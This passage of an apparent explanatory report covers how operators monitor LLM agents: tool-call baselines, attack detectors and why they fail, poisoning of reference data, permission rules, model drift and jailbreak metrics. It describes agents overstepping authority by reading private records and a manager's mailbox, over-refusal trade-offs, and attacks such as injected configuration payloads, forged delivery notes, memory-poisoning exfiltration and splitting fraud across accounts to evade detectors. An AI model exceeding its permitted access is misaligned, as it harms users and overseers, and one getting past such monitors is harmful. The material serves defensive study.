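All the honest clients were simulated, and most drew images at random from a dataset. None of the 15 honest clients on the digit model caused a false alarm, but with so few clients, the true share that would cause one could be as high as 18%.

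The shop's provider would face the car problem every day, because dozens of customers ask where their parcel is in nearly the same words, so an honest shop's queries would bunch together too. The provider would also have to choose a measure of distance between texts and check whether the distances between honest queries follow a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues tested only image models trained from scratch, and they note that newer extraction attacks start from pre-trained models.

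### Learning the normal order of tool calls

An agent does most of its damage through tools, so its tool calls are an obvious thing to monitor, but normal sequences of calls vary a lot. *Taxi* (2026) measured this variation in four agents that examine flagged code. The uncertainty about an agent's next step was about 4.2 bits, equivalent to guessing among 18 equally likely steps. Knowing the current step cut it to 3.3 bits, or about 10 steps, and also knowing the step before that barely reduced it further.

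In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that needs only a log of which tools an agent called, in what order, and with what inputs and outputs. The detector arranges the tools in levels by the order in which past runs used them, then cuts each run into short units that follow those levels. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to the orthopaedic department. The detector flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one whose conditions don't hold.

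The experiment used two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests. Each agent had 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs came from malicious tasks or tool responses that led to an unfamiliar sequence of steps. The other half kept a familiar sequence but had wrong content, such as sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

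Liu and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates, but the counts below follow from their precision and accuracy on a test with 300 runs of each kind.

| Agent | Model that checks the conditions | Abnormal runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 289 (96%) | 10 (3%) |
| Clinic | Gemma-3-27B | 280 (93%) | 108 (36%) |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 280 (93%) | 21 (7%) |
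| Purchasing | Gemma-3-27B | 214 (71%) | 65 (22%) |

The learned profile helped. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 caught only 233 of the clinic's abnormal runs, with about 15 false alarms. But an operator who switched to a cheaper checking model could get ten times as many false alarms.

The team also tested a real agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, staff who attack its own systems to test them, altered the sequence of steps in 140 runs, and the detector caught 132. In one attack, a hidden payload in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying the findings. This is better evidence than the simulations, but it is incomplete because the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the company's ordinary traffic.

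### A profile of the shop's assistant

To use this method, the shop would log every tool call during its four-week reference period. Suppose an order look-up also returns the delivery note and shows whether the warehouse has received the parcel. The detector might learn that every refund follows a look-up showing either a returned parcel or a report of damage.

If an injected instruction made the assistant issue a refund without looking anything up, the sequence of calls would be unfamiliar. If the assistant issued a refund because a fraudster's delivery note claimed that staff had approved it, the sequence would be familiar but the usual conditions for a refund wouldn't be met. The detector would miss this second case if staff really do approve some refunds in delivery notes, because the profile would then include such notes as a normal reason to pay.

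With a 3% false-alarm rate, the shop would get about 15 false alarms a day from its 500 conversations. Running the detector only on the 30 or so that end in a refund would cut that to about one a day, but it would miss harm that involves no refund, such as a leaked address.

### What the arguments contain

A detector might save computation by using only metadata, such as tool names. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much this weakens detection, using 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from a benchmark. The attacks changed a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both.

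A detector that used only each tool's name, a fingerprint of its inputs and the length of its response reached an AUC of 0.64. When it used the content of the inputs and responses instead, it reached 0.92. The best method, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.975, catching 93% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagging 7% of normal ones. On another benchmark with far more tools and shorter sessions, the same method caught 64% and wrongly flagged 27%.

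The metadata result suggests that the shop's nightly table of tools, steps and refund sizes would do little to identify the bad refunds.

Zavrak trained these detectors on labelled attacks as well as normal sessions, so they did not rely on a baseline alone. Training first on normal sessions did not reliably improve them. The normal sessions came from eight models but the attacked sessions all came from one, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise that model's style.

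### Results that don't carry over

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of these detectors. In test sets that contained both normal and abnormal behaviour, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the set, far more than most operators are likely to see. None of the evaluations varied that share.

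One detector tested on *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic agent runs, had an AUC of 0.88. If 2% of runs were attacks, it would produce about 12 false alerts for every true one, because harmless runs would far outnumber attacks (the base-rate problem). The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless runs included to catch detectors that react to unusual wording. The same detector would therefore raise more false alarms at a shop where more customers word their requests unusually.

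*DriftNet* (2026) reports 14 false alarms from its detector. In 12 of them, the detector gave a probability of attack above 0.99, so raising the threshold may not help much. Many of the false alarms involved routine work that resembles an attack, such as installing a security patch or opening an external website.

The most worrying result is that detectors can fail on data from a new source. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on *AgentDrift* and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of the same methods reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. It seems to have learned how each dataset was written. In *AgentDrift*, for instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the normal training runs but only 5% of the attacked ones. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will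 work on the shop's logs.

One monitor, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did transfer, with no training on either benchmark. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either of two models. At a 2% attack rate, however, fewer than 10% of its alerts would be real with the open model. With the commercial model, about 32% would be real on AgentDojo but only 5% on *AgentDrift*.

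AlignmentCheck compares an action with the task, whereas a baseline compares it with past behaviour. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that some behaviour is abnormal only in relation to what the user wanted. Refunding an order is normal for the shop's assistant, but not when the customer only asked for a delivery date.

### When overstepping is normal

Anyone who relies on a learned baseline also assumes that normal behaviour is acceptable. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether agents stay within their authority when nobody is attacking them. They use "authorization drift" to mean that an agent goes beyond what its task permits, which it can do without departing from a baseline.

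They define the boundary as

$$B = (D, T, S, H)$$

where *D* is the data the agent may read, *T* the tools it may use, *S* the scope of the task and *H* how long the agent may keep working on it. If *φ*(*a<sub>i</sub>*, *B*) is 1 when action *a<sub>i</sub>* crosses the boundary and 0 otherwise, a run of *n* actions contains a violation when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(a_i, B) > 0$$

The benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. In one example, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact record it needs. An agent that oversteps also reads the private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. A program finds violations by comparing each tool call with a list prepared for that task.

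The table shows results for 13 models, each of which attempted the tasks four times.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Tasks with a violation in at least one run | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.7% | 65.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.5% | 61.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.0% | 59.5% | 90.3% |
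| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 56.5% | 91.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9% | 57.4% | 70.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32.3% | 49.0% | 82.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 25.0% | 40.2% | 81.3% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 23.6% | 35.0% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.8% | 25.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 21.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.9% | 6.7% | 26.9% |

Each model's overall violation rate had a standard deviation of less than 2 percentage points across sets of runs. When one of the top three models committed a violation on a task at all, it did so in roughly 85% of its runs on that task. Reading too much data was the most common violation overall.

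Models that completed more tasks generally committed more violations, and Llama-4-Maverick's low violation rate mostly reflects how few tasks it completed. But completing a task rarely required a violation, since on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished without any.

Cao and colleagues make clear that these rates don't describe everyday use. They designed the tasks to be tempting and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs crossed a boundary. One of the two models in those trials was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may help explain why it has the highest rate in the table. A reviewer who checked 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. The recurrence of boundary crossings is therefore more convincing than the exact percentages.

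That recurrence is a serious problem for a learned baseline. Suppose the shop's assistant reads other customers' orders in 40% of conversations because the comparison is useful. The reference period would contain about 5,600 such conversations, and the detector would learn to treat them as normal. It might then raise an alarm when an update stopped this behaviour. A permission rule that limits the assistant to the current customer's orders would block the first attempt.

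### Attacks that look like normal use

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that make an agent email out information from its memory. Of 4,360 harmless sessions, the detector flagged every one in which the agent recalled something and then sent an email. Stealing information and sending an ordinary status update involve the same operations and differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector doesn't check.

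Reading the content helps detect attacks, but it isn't always enough. One of Zavrak's detectors caught 87% of attacks that changed both a tool's inputs and its outputs, but only 21 of 57 (37%) that changed the inputs alone. A small change to the text, such as replacing one file path with another, can greatly change the result. Likewise, a fraudulent £40 refund may differ from a legitimate one only in the order number.

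A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss many anomalies. On logs from ordinary computers, *From Noise to Signal* (2026) found that OpenSearch's anomaly detector raised no false alarms in 24 normal scenarios but caught only 13 of 51 abnormal ones. A Llama model caught 45 and raised two false alarms.

Attackers who know how a detector works can adapt to it. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, and only one tested for this.

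### Attacks spread over accounts or days

A detector that checks one client or one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern that appears only across many. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if an attacker divides the queries among enough accounts. A detector that checks the shop's conversations one at a time has the same limit. It could miss 30 accounts that each obtain one false refund in a month, because each conversation may look normal.

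Adding up the refunds helps only if the increase is large. If the daily count has a standard deviation *σ* of 5.3 and fraud adds *δ* refunds a day, the shop needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

days for an 80% chance of a significant result, assuming it knows the normal average exactly. Five extra refunds a day would take about 9 days to detect. One extra refund a day would take about 220, and the seasons would have changed the normal average by then. Matching each refund with a returned parcel could expose the first fraud within three weeks, whatever the total.

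### Attacks in the reference data

If an attack is already under way when an operator collects reference data, the detector learns the attack as part of normal use. Rubinstein and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2009, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) summarises their finding that poisoned data shifts a detector's model of what is normal. Detectors based on principal component analysis (PCA) are particularly vulnerable. PCA finds the directions in which normal traffic varies most, and the detector flags traffic that doesn't fit them. Traffic that adds enough variation in a new direction can make that direction look normal too.

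The shift can happen gradually when a detector keeps learning, as most have to. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) studies detectors that regularly retrain on a limited number of recent observations. It considers several constraints on an attacker, including the share of traffic the attacker controls. This suggests that a simple precaution for the shop is to limit how much any one customer can contribute to the reference data.

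Liu and colleagues' detector has a different weakness, because its design lets new data add relationships between tools to the profile but never remove them. If an attacked run gets into the reference data, the detector could keep accepting that run's tool sequence until somebody rebuilds the profile.

Even a short attack can distort a simple limit. Suppose the shop sets its limit at three standard deviations above the average for a 28-day reference period, and fraudsters obtained 20 extra refunds on each of four days in that period. The extra refunds would increase both the average and the standard deviation, raising the limit from about 46 refunds a day to about 59.

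The median is harder to move than the average. A limit based on it would be

$$\text{limit} = \operatorname{median}(x) + 3 \times 1.48 \times \operatorname{median}\left(\left|x-\operatorname{median}(x)\right|\right)$$

where *x* is the daily count and the factor 1.48 puts the last term on the same scale as a standard deviation. This limit would be about 51. If the same fraud resumed later, the clean limit would catch it on about four days in five, the median-based limit on nearly half of days, and the ordinary limit on only about one day in 25. The median reduces the damage, but it doesn't replace checking the reference refunds against the warehouse's records.

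*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) tested defences for detectors that monitor industrial plants. Lowering the alarm threshold made poisoning harder, but lowering it too far caused false alarms. Running the detector on longer sequences also helped, and reduced its overall detection score by only 2% to 4%. The paper also proposes running two detectors in parallel, one on short sequences and one on long ones, so that an attacker would have to poison both at once.

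### Tools and models that keep changing

Legitimate changes can make a baseline outdated within weeks. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding tool names that their detectors had learned. As the share of recognisable tool calls fell from 100% to zero, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 5% to 74%. When they also hid some tool names during training, the second detector's rate stayed between 5% and 7%. This is an easy precaution for anyone who expects to add tools, although the detector still became worse at telling attacks from normal runs.

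A new model can change the baseline even if the tools stay the same. In *Taxi*, Gemini 3 Pro went back and forth between locating code and reading it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often made several attempts in a row to recover from errors. Claude and DeepSeek tended to consult a tool that lists vulnerability patterns just before reaching a conclusion, which the Gemini models rarely did. A profile learned from one of these agents would probably flag much of another's legitimate work.

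After each update, the shop can therefore either keep the old profile and put up with false alarms, or learn a new one, which gives little protection until it is finished. A shop that updates its assistant every month and needs four weeks of reference data would hardly ever have a finished profile.

### Combining baselines with fixed rules

Permission rules avoid several of these problems because they don't depend on past behaviour. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how a monitor can enforce them. It holds each tool call before it runs and works out what state the system would be in afterwards. If the current state is *s<sub>k</sub>* and the call is *t<sub>k</sub>*, the next state would be

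$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

The monitor checks whether the policy forbids this state. If it does, the monitor blocks the call, leaves the system unchanged and sends the agent the reason. Otherwise, the call goes ahead.

For the shop, the state could include who the customer is, which parcels have come back and how much the assistant has refunded that day. A rule could forbid any refund above £20 that has no matching return. The rule would work from the first day, and odd traffic could not retrain it. However, somebody has to write it, and it depends on the warehouse's records being accurate.

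Defenders of learned baselines object that nobody can write rules for everything a flexible agent might do. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, criticise earlier systems on these grounds, since many need a separate policy for each agent and some block too much useful work. Yet their own defence doesn't rely on learning alone. It has three layers:

1. A classifier compares each proposed action with past runs, including where every value came from, and allows it, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
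2. For unclear actions, a fixed check allows the call if its sensitive values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources.
3. A language model compares whatever remains with the user's request.

On two benchmarks, the combination blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. This supports combining the methods, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on live traffic. If the system also allowed 95.1% of the shop's honest refunds, it would wrongly block one or two a day, which staff could easily approve by hand.

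Unlike a silent alarm, blocking can disrupt legitimate work. *AgentGuard* (2026) learned rules from abnormal runs of a coding agent and enforced them on 100 tasks. Abnormal behaviour fell by 33 to 52 percentage points, but unnecessary refusals rose by about 19 points. The share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 49% to 42%, although that difference could be due to chance.

Baselines and rules tend to miss different things, as some cases from the shop illustrate.

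| What happens | Learned baseline | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant issues a refund without looking up the order | Probably raises an alarm | Blocks it, if the rule requires a look-up |
| A false delivery note leads to a £150 refund with no return | Raises an alarm only if past refunds never relied on such notes | Blocks it, if the rule requires a return |
| The assistant habitually reads other customers' orders | Treats it as normal | Blocks it, if access covers only the current customer |
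| The assistant looks up 200 of one business customer's own orders in a conversation | Probably raises an alarm | Allows it, unless somebody thought to set a limit |
| Thirty accounts each claim £15 for goods they keep | Sees nothing odd in any one conversation | Allows it, because each claim is under £20 |

The shop should start with the rules, because they need no reference data and cover its most expensive risk. It can then use a learned baseline to look for behaviour that the rules don't cover. The number of calls the rules block each day is also a useful measurement. If it rises from 2 to 10, either somebody is testing the assistant's limits or an update has changed how it behaves, and the shop can investigate before a refund gets through.

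## Deployed models measured repeatedly over time

The experiments on fine-tuning and hijacked agents changed or attacked a model under controlled conditions. Researchers have also given commercial models the same test on two or more dates to learn how much the models change in ordinary service. Most of these studies measure general behaviour, and only some include attacks.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

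The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as dated snapshots, so the researchers could send them the same questions. They set the temperature to 0.1 to keep randomness low. The table gives some results from the paper's final version.

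| Task | What the percentage counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 numbers, prime or composite | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak | Direct answers | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| 50 programming problems | Code that passes as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
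| The same code with extra text removed | Code that passes | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The one in the table is a story in which the model plays an unfiltered, amoral chatbot. It had the most votes in a large public collection, and a developer can easily train a model to refuse such a famous prompt. The fall from 78% to 31% therefore shows that GPT-4 became better at resisting this attack, but is weak evidence of how well it resists new ones.

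Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. With only 100 questions, GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 direct answers is a borderline case, but GPT-4's fall from 21 to 5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the same question. They asked each version 1,506 opinion-poll questions twice, and the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the difference. Kaplan calls the same-version figures the closest published counterpart to his null test, and adds that none of the repeated studies he reviewed reports the smallest change it could have detected.

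On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. An operator would have needed to count changed answers, not just track accuracy, to notice how much the model's behaviour had changed.

### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the figures from the paper's first version, in which GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

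In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected that the study had measured behaviour, not capability. A model may be able to do a task but not do it in response to a particular prompt. Most of a model's abilities come from its initial training, which is expensive and happens once. Fine-tuning happens often and can change which abilities a prompt brings out.

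Their strongest evidence was that every number in the first version was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the default answer had changed.

The final version of the paper added 500 composites, which makes it possible to check this conclusion. The June version labelled nearly 99% of all the numbers composite, so its 51.1% accuracy is about what it would score by always giving the same answer. The March version scored 84.0% overall, so if it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it also got about 70% of the composites right.

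The results probably disagree because the two groups tested different kinds of composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and removed any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same range, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30 and more than half are even. The March version could apparently identify many composites with small factors but not those with only large ones.

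The June version may still have had this ability. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap appeared only when the March version reasoned and the June version didn't. The study didn't include a prompt that made the June version reason, so it couldn't test whether the ability was lost. The critics' objection holds, although their description of all four models as "equally awful" is too harsh for the results on the easy numbers.

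The objection is even stronger for programming. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, so the testing site rejected the code as invalid. Without the extra text, GPT-4 solved 26 of 50 problems in March and 35 in June. The improvement is borderline statistically significant, but there is no sign of a decline.

The drop from 52% to 10% still matters to an operator. If the shop's software expects a refund request in a fixed format and an update adds a friendly sentence in front of it, the refund fails however capable the model is. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about products built on these models. An update can also fix a format problem. In a program that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often ignored the format the program required.

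The distinction between behaviour and ability matters for security because refusing is a behaviour. A model that declines a harmful request may still be able to fulfil it, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to do so. A lower attack success rate shows that the tested prompts work less often, but the model may still have the ability.

### The same name at two dates

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots encourage delusions. They tested a single model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, and compared the results with an earlier run of the same test, whereas the 2023 comparison used versions with different labels. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful ones,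 such as suggesting outside help, and weighted each by its strength.

In August 2025, the harmful score was roughly ten times the helpful score. In early October, the helpful score was about ten times the harmful score. An AI grader produced both figures. Two human graders also read the October conversations and put the ratio of helpful to harmful behaviour at about 2.6 to 1, so the reversal is much better supported than its exact size.

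The August results came from SpiralBench, the project that designed the test, so a difference in procedure could have contributed. But GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, which makes a general change in the procedure or the grader less likely.

The change was consistent with OpenAI's documentation, which says that the name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT" and so would refer to different versions over time. A result for a fixed version remains valid for that version, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such changes make safety testing practically worthless. An operator should record whether a name refers to a fixed version or one that can change, and treat any baseline for the second kind as provisional.

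In the same experiment, GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through OpenAI's API, although OpenAI describes the two as closely matched. Anyone who recorded a baseline through one and later tested through the other could mistake this difference for drift.

Google's Gemini endpoints also changed twice while researchers were designing the test for *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which measured whether models try to persuade people of harmful things. The researchers therefore tested three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, May and June 2025. In two extreme categories, one of them physical violence, the newest version attempted persuasion at a rate about 50 percentage points lower. The paper attributes part of this improvement to its own research. If Google did respond to the test, some of the improvement may be specific to requests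 of that kind.

### An uncertain silent update

A dated name should be safer than a moving one. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, claims that even a dated GPT-4o endpoint changed between May and June 2026. In this experiment, GPT-4o judged the answers of an agent that could choose among 11 prompting strategies. After each verdict, the agent raised or lowered the weight of the strategy it had used. The main measure is

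$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

where *w<sub>B</sub>* is the agent's set of weights after training on tasks of type *B* alone, and *w<sub>A→B</sub>* is the set after training on type *A* first. A value of zero means that the earlier training made no difference.

In May, eight runs that moved from text tasks to visual ones gave values from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, eight runs with the same endpoint name gave exactly zero. Chance can't explain the gap, and Liu considers a silent update the only plausible explanation.

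The paper's later data weaken that inference. The June runs accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary, but a rerun on 27 June through a different service showed the effect again at about its May strength. If OpenAI had changed the model, the old behaviour shouldn't have returned under the same name, unless the two services used different versions.

An exact zero is also suspicious because every verdict, win or loss, changes the agent's weights, so even a judge with new preferences should produce small differences between runs. Perhaps the intermediary served a different model, or the program failed to read the verdicts. The paper sets aside another GPT-4o result of zero as a data artifact. Two other judges also produced many zeros, which could also come from a fault in the program.

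The case is therefore a useful warning about measurement, but weak evidence that OpenAI changed a dated model version. Stored copies of the raw verdicts might have shown whether it did. Liu recommends re-baselining every month, but the shop's own rule of finding the cause of a change before re-baselining is safer.

### From one release to the next

When a provider withdraws a model version, its customers have to move to the successor. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested whether successors were safer in four families of models that accept text and images. Professional red teamers wrote 726 harmful prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. The researchers gave the same prompts to the old and new versions, and human raters judged how harmful the replies were.

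The table averages the attack success rates for the two kinds of prompt and compares the resulting changes with the overall changes the paper reports.

| Earlier model and successor | Earlier rate | Later rate | Change from these rates | Change the paper states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 5.5% | 26.8% | +21 points | +8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 3% | About 19.5% | At least +16 points | +10% |
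| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 67.5% | 55% | −12.5 points | −7% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 34% | 34.5% | About 0 | −5% |

The last two columns should agree but don't. The paper also reports that text-only attacks on GPT became 4% less successful, although the success rates it gives for those attacks rise from 4.3% to 26.2%. Both columns show GPT and Claude getting worse and Pixtral getting better, so the directions may be right, but the sizes of the changes aren't reliable until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

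The raters changed too, from a group of 17 to a group of 12. A stricter group could have raised the later rates, though that wouldn't explain why Pixtral's fell. Ford and colleagues could have checked whether the later group was stricter by having it rate some of the earlier replies.

A refusal counts as harmless, and the newer GPT and Claude models refused less often. Some of their extra harmful replies may therefore result from answering more questions in general. The test contained only harmful prompts, so it can't show whether customers with harmless requests benefited.

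In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03. One model, Airavata, refused about 41% of harmless prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe replies to about 12% of harmful ones.

They also report that refusal is more stable within a family of models than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the refusal rate on harmless prompts in a hate-speech test rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, while unsafe replies stayed below 0.12%. The Qwen models rarely refused in any generation. This pattern is plausible because a developer is likely to reuse its training methods, but the differences between families weren't statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for unsafe replies).

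When the shop updates its assistant, it shouldn't rely on Hasan and Biswas's suggestion that one model gives a reasonable picture of its family's safety. They ran fixed open models on their own machines, with no provider filters that could change, and the multimodal results point to large differences between generations of commercial models.

### Testing an update before using it

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that operators treat each model update like a new version of any other software component. The operator writes down what the model must do, groups the tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and holds back an update that fails in any group. For the shop, the groups could be refunds, customers' private data, and the format of tool calls, and one wrongful refund would block an update even if it passed every format test.

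In one test, researchers ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, entering each prompt three to five times by hand on Claude's website. The output changed most on tasks that asked for structured data. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer of information, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Code for database queries and logins was mostly stable.

Claude Sonnet 4's code for one database function passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. Ordinary randomness is at least as likely, because they also saw identical prompts produce code that passed in one run and failed in another. Five runs are too few to tell, since five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. They call the trial exploratory and list the number of runs and the choice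 of thresholds as open problems.

### Why attack success rates don't line up

The shop most wants to know whether each new model resists prompt injection better than the last. Developers often publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models, but comparing the rates from successive cards may not show this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from such comparisons lack support, because the rates measure different things or measure the intended thing badly.

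The number of attempts can change a rate more than a new model does. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

At *p* = 2%, this gives 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. A developer that reported single attempts last year and the best of ten this year would seem to have a far weaker model, even if the model had not changed.

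The formula can't reliably convert one rate into the other, because some attacks succeed much more often than others. Suppose a tenth of the attacks succeed 20% of the time and the rest never do. A single attempt still has a 2% success rate, but with ten attempts at each attack, only 9% of the attacks succeed at least once, and with a hundred attempts, 10% do. The shop needs results for both numbers of attempts on the same model.

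The choice of attacks can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the shop runs 400 attacks that each have a 5% chance of succeeding. About 20 succeed, and the shop saves those 20 to test the next version. If the next version is no better, only about one of the 20 will succeed, and the success rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 5%. To avoid this, the shop has to keep the failed attacks as well, or run the saved ones again on the old version.

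*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) studied whether the date in a system prompt affects safety results. It had this problem with its 786 jailbreak prompts, which had all succeeded under one date. It also used 100 harmless prompts that were not selected by outcome. Plausible dates had no significant effect on how often models refused the harmless prompts. Some remote dates, such as 1941, had a large effect, raising one small Llama model's refusal rate from 9% to between 24% and 31%.

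For two reasoning models, changing the date in the prompt to another plausible date altered 10% to 14% of outcomes. Rerunning the test with the same date but the requests in a different order altered 8% to 9%, so most of that change was noise. The shop can include today's date in its assistant's prompt with little concern, but a fault that sets the date to 1941 could look like drift in the model.

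The rest of the conversation can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) varied the context while keeping the model and the attack the same, and found that a single attack success rate measured without any special context may not fully reflect how well a model resists attack. For example, an injected instruction that fails in the first message might work after a long discussion about returns.

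Safeguards outside the model can also cause a break in a series. A provider may test the bare model in one release and the model with its filters in the next. The rate would fall, but a customer who uses the model without those filters would not benefit. Both rates are useful if the provider clearly labels which one describes the model alone and which describes the product.

Some testers measure effort instead, such as the hours an expert team needs to find a working attack. This measure is still informative when nearly all known attacks fail. But a team that broke the previous version may need less time because of what it learned, even if the new safeguards are stronger. If a team gives up after 40 hours, the result shows only that the attack would take that team longer than 40 hours. The hours are comparable only if the teams have similar skill, tools and access, and aim for the same result.

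### Keeping a series comparable

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a full procedure for running, grading and reporting jailbreak tests. According to the paper, choices outside the attacks could still influence results in earlier work, which made it hard to separate a system's robustness from how it was tested. The benchmark measures robustness under attack with a paired method introduced in version 0.5.

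Pairing each harmful question with a version that contains an attack is helpful, but a series should report the rate of direct answers for both versions, not just the difference between them. In the 2023 study, the jailbreak raised GPT-3.5's rate of direct answers by 98 percentage points in March and 88 in June. More than half of this apparent 10-point improvement arose because GPT-3.5 answered more of the plain harmful questions in June, which is worse.

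A shop or a developer that wants a comparable series would hold the following things fixed.

| Part of the test | What stays the same | What to do if it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The whole list, including attacks that failed | Run the old and new lists on one version of the model |
| Attempts | The number of tries at each attack | Record every try, so that others can calculate either rate |
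| Safeguards | The filters, tools and interface around the model | Test one version with the old safeguards and the new ones |
| Settings | The system prompt, temperature and reasoning | Test both settings on the same version |
| Scoring | The grader and the definition of success | Grade the stored replies again |

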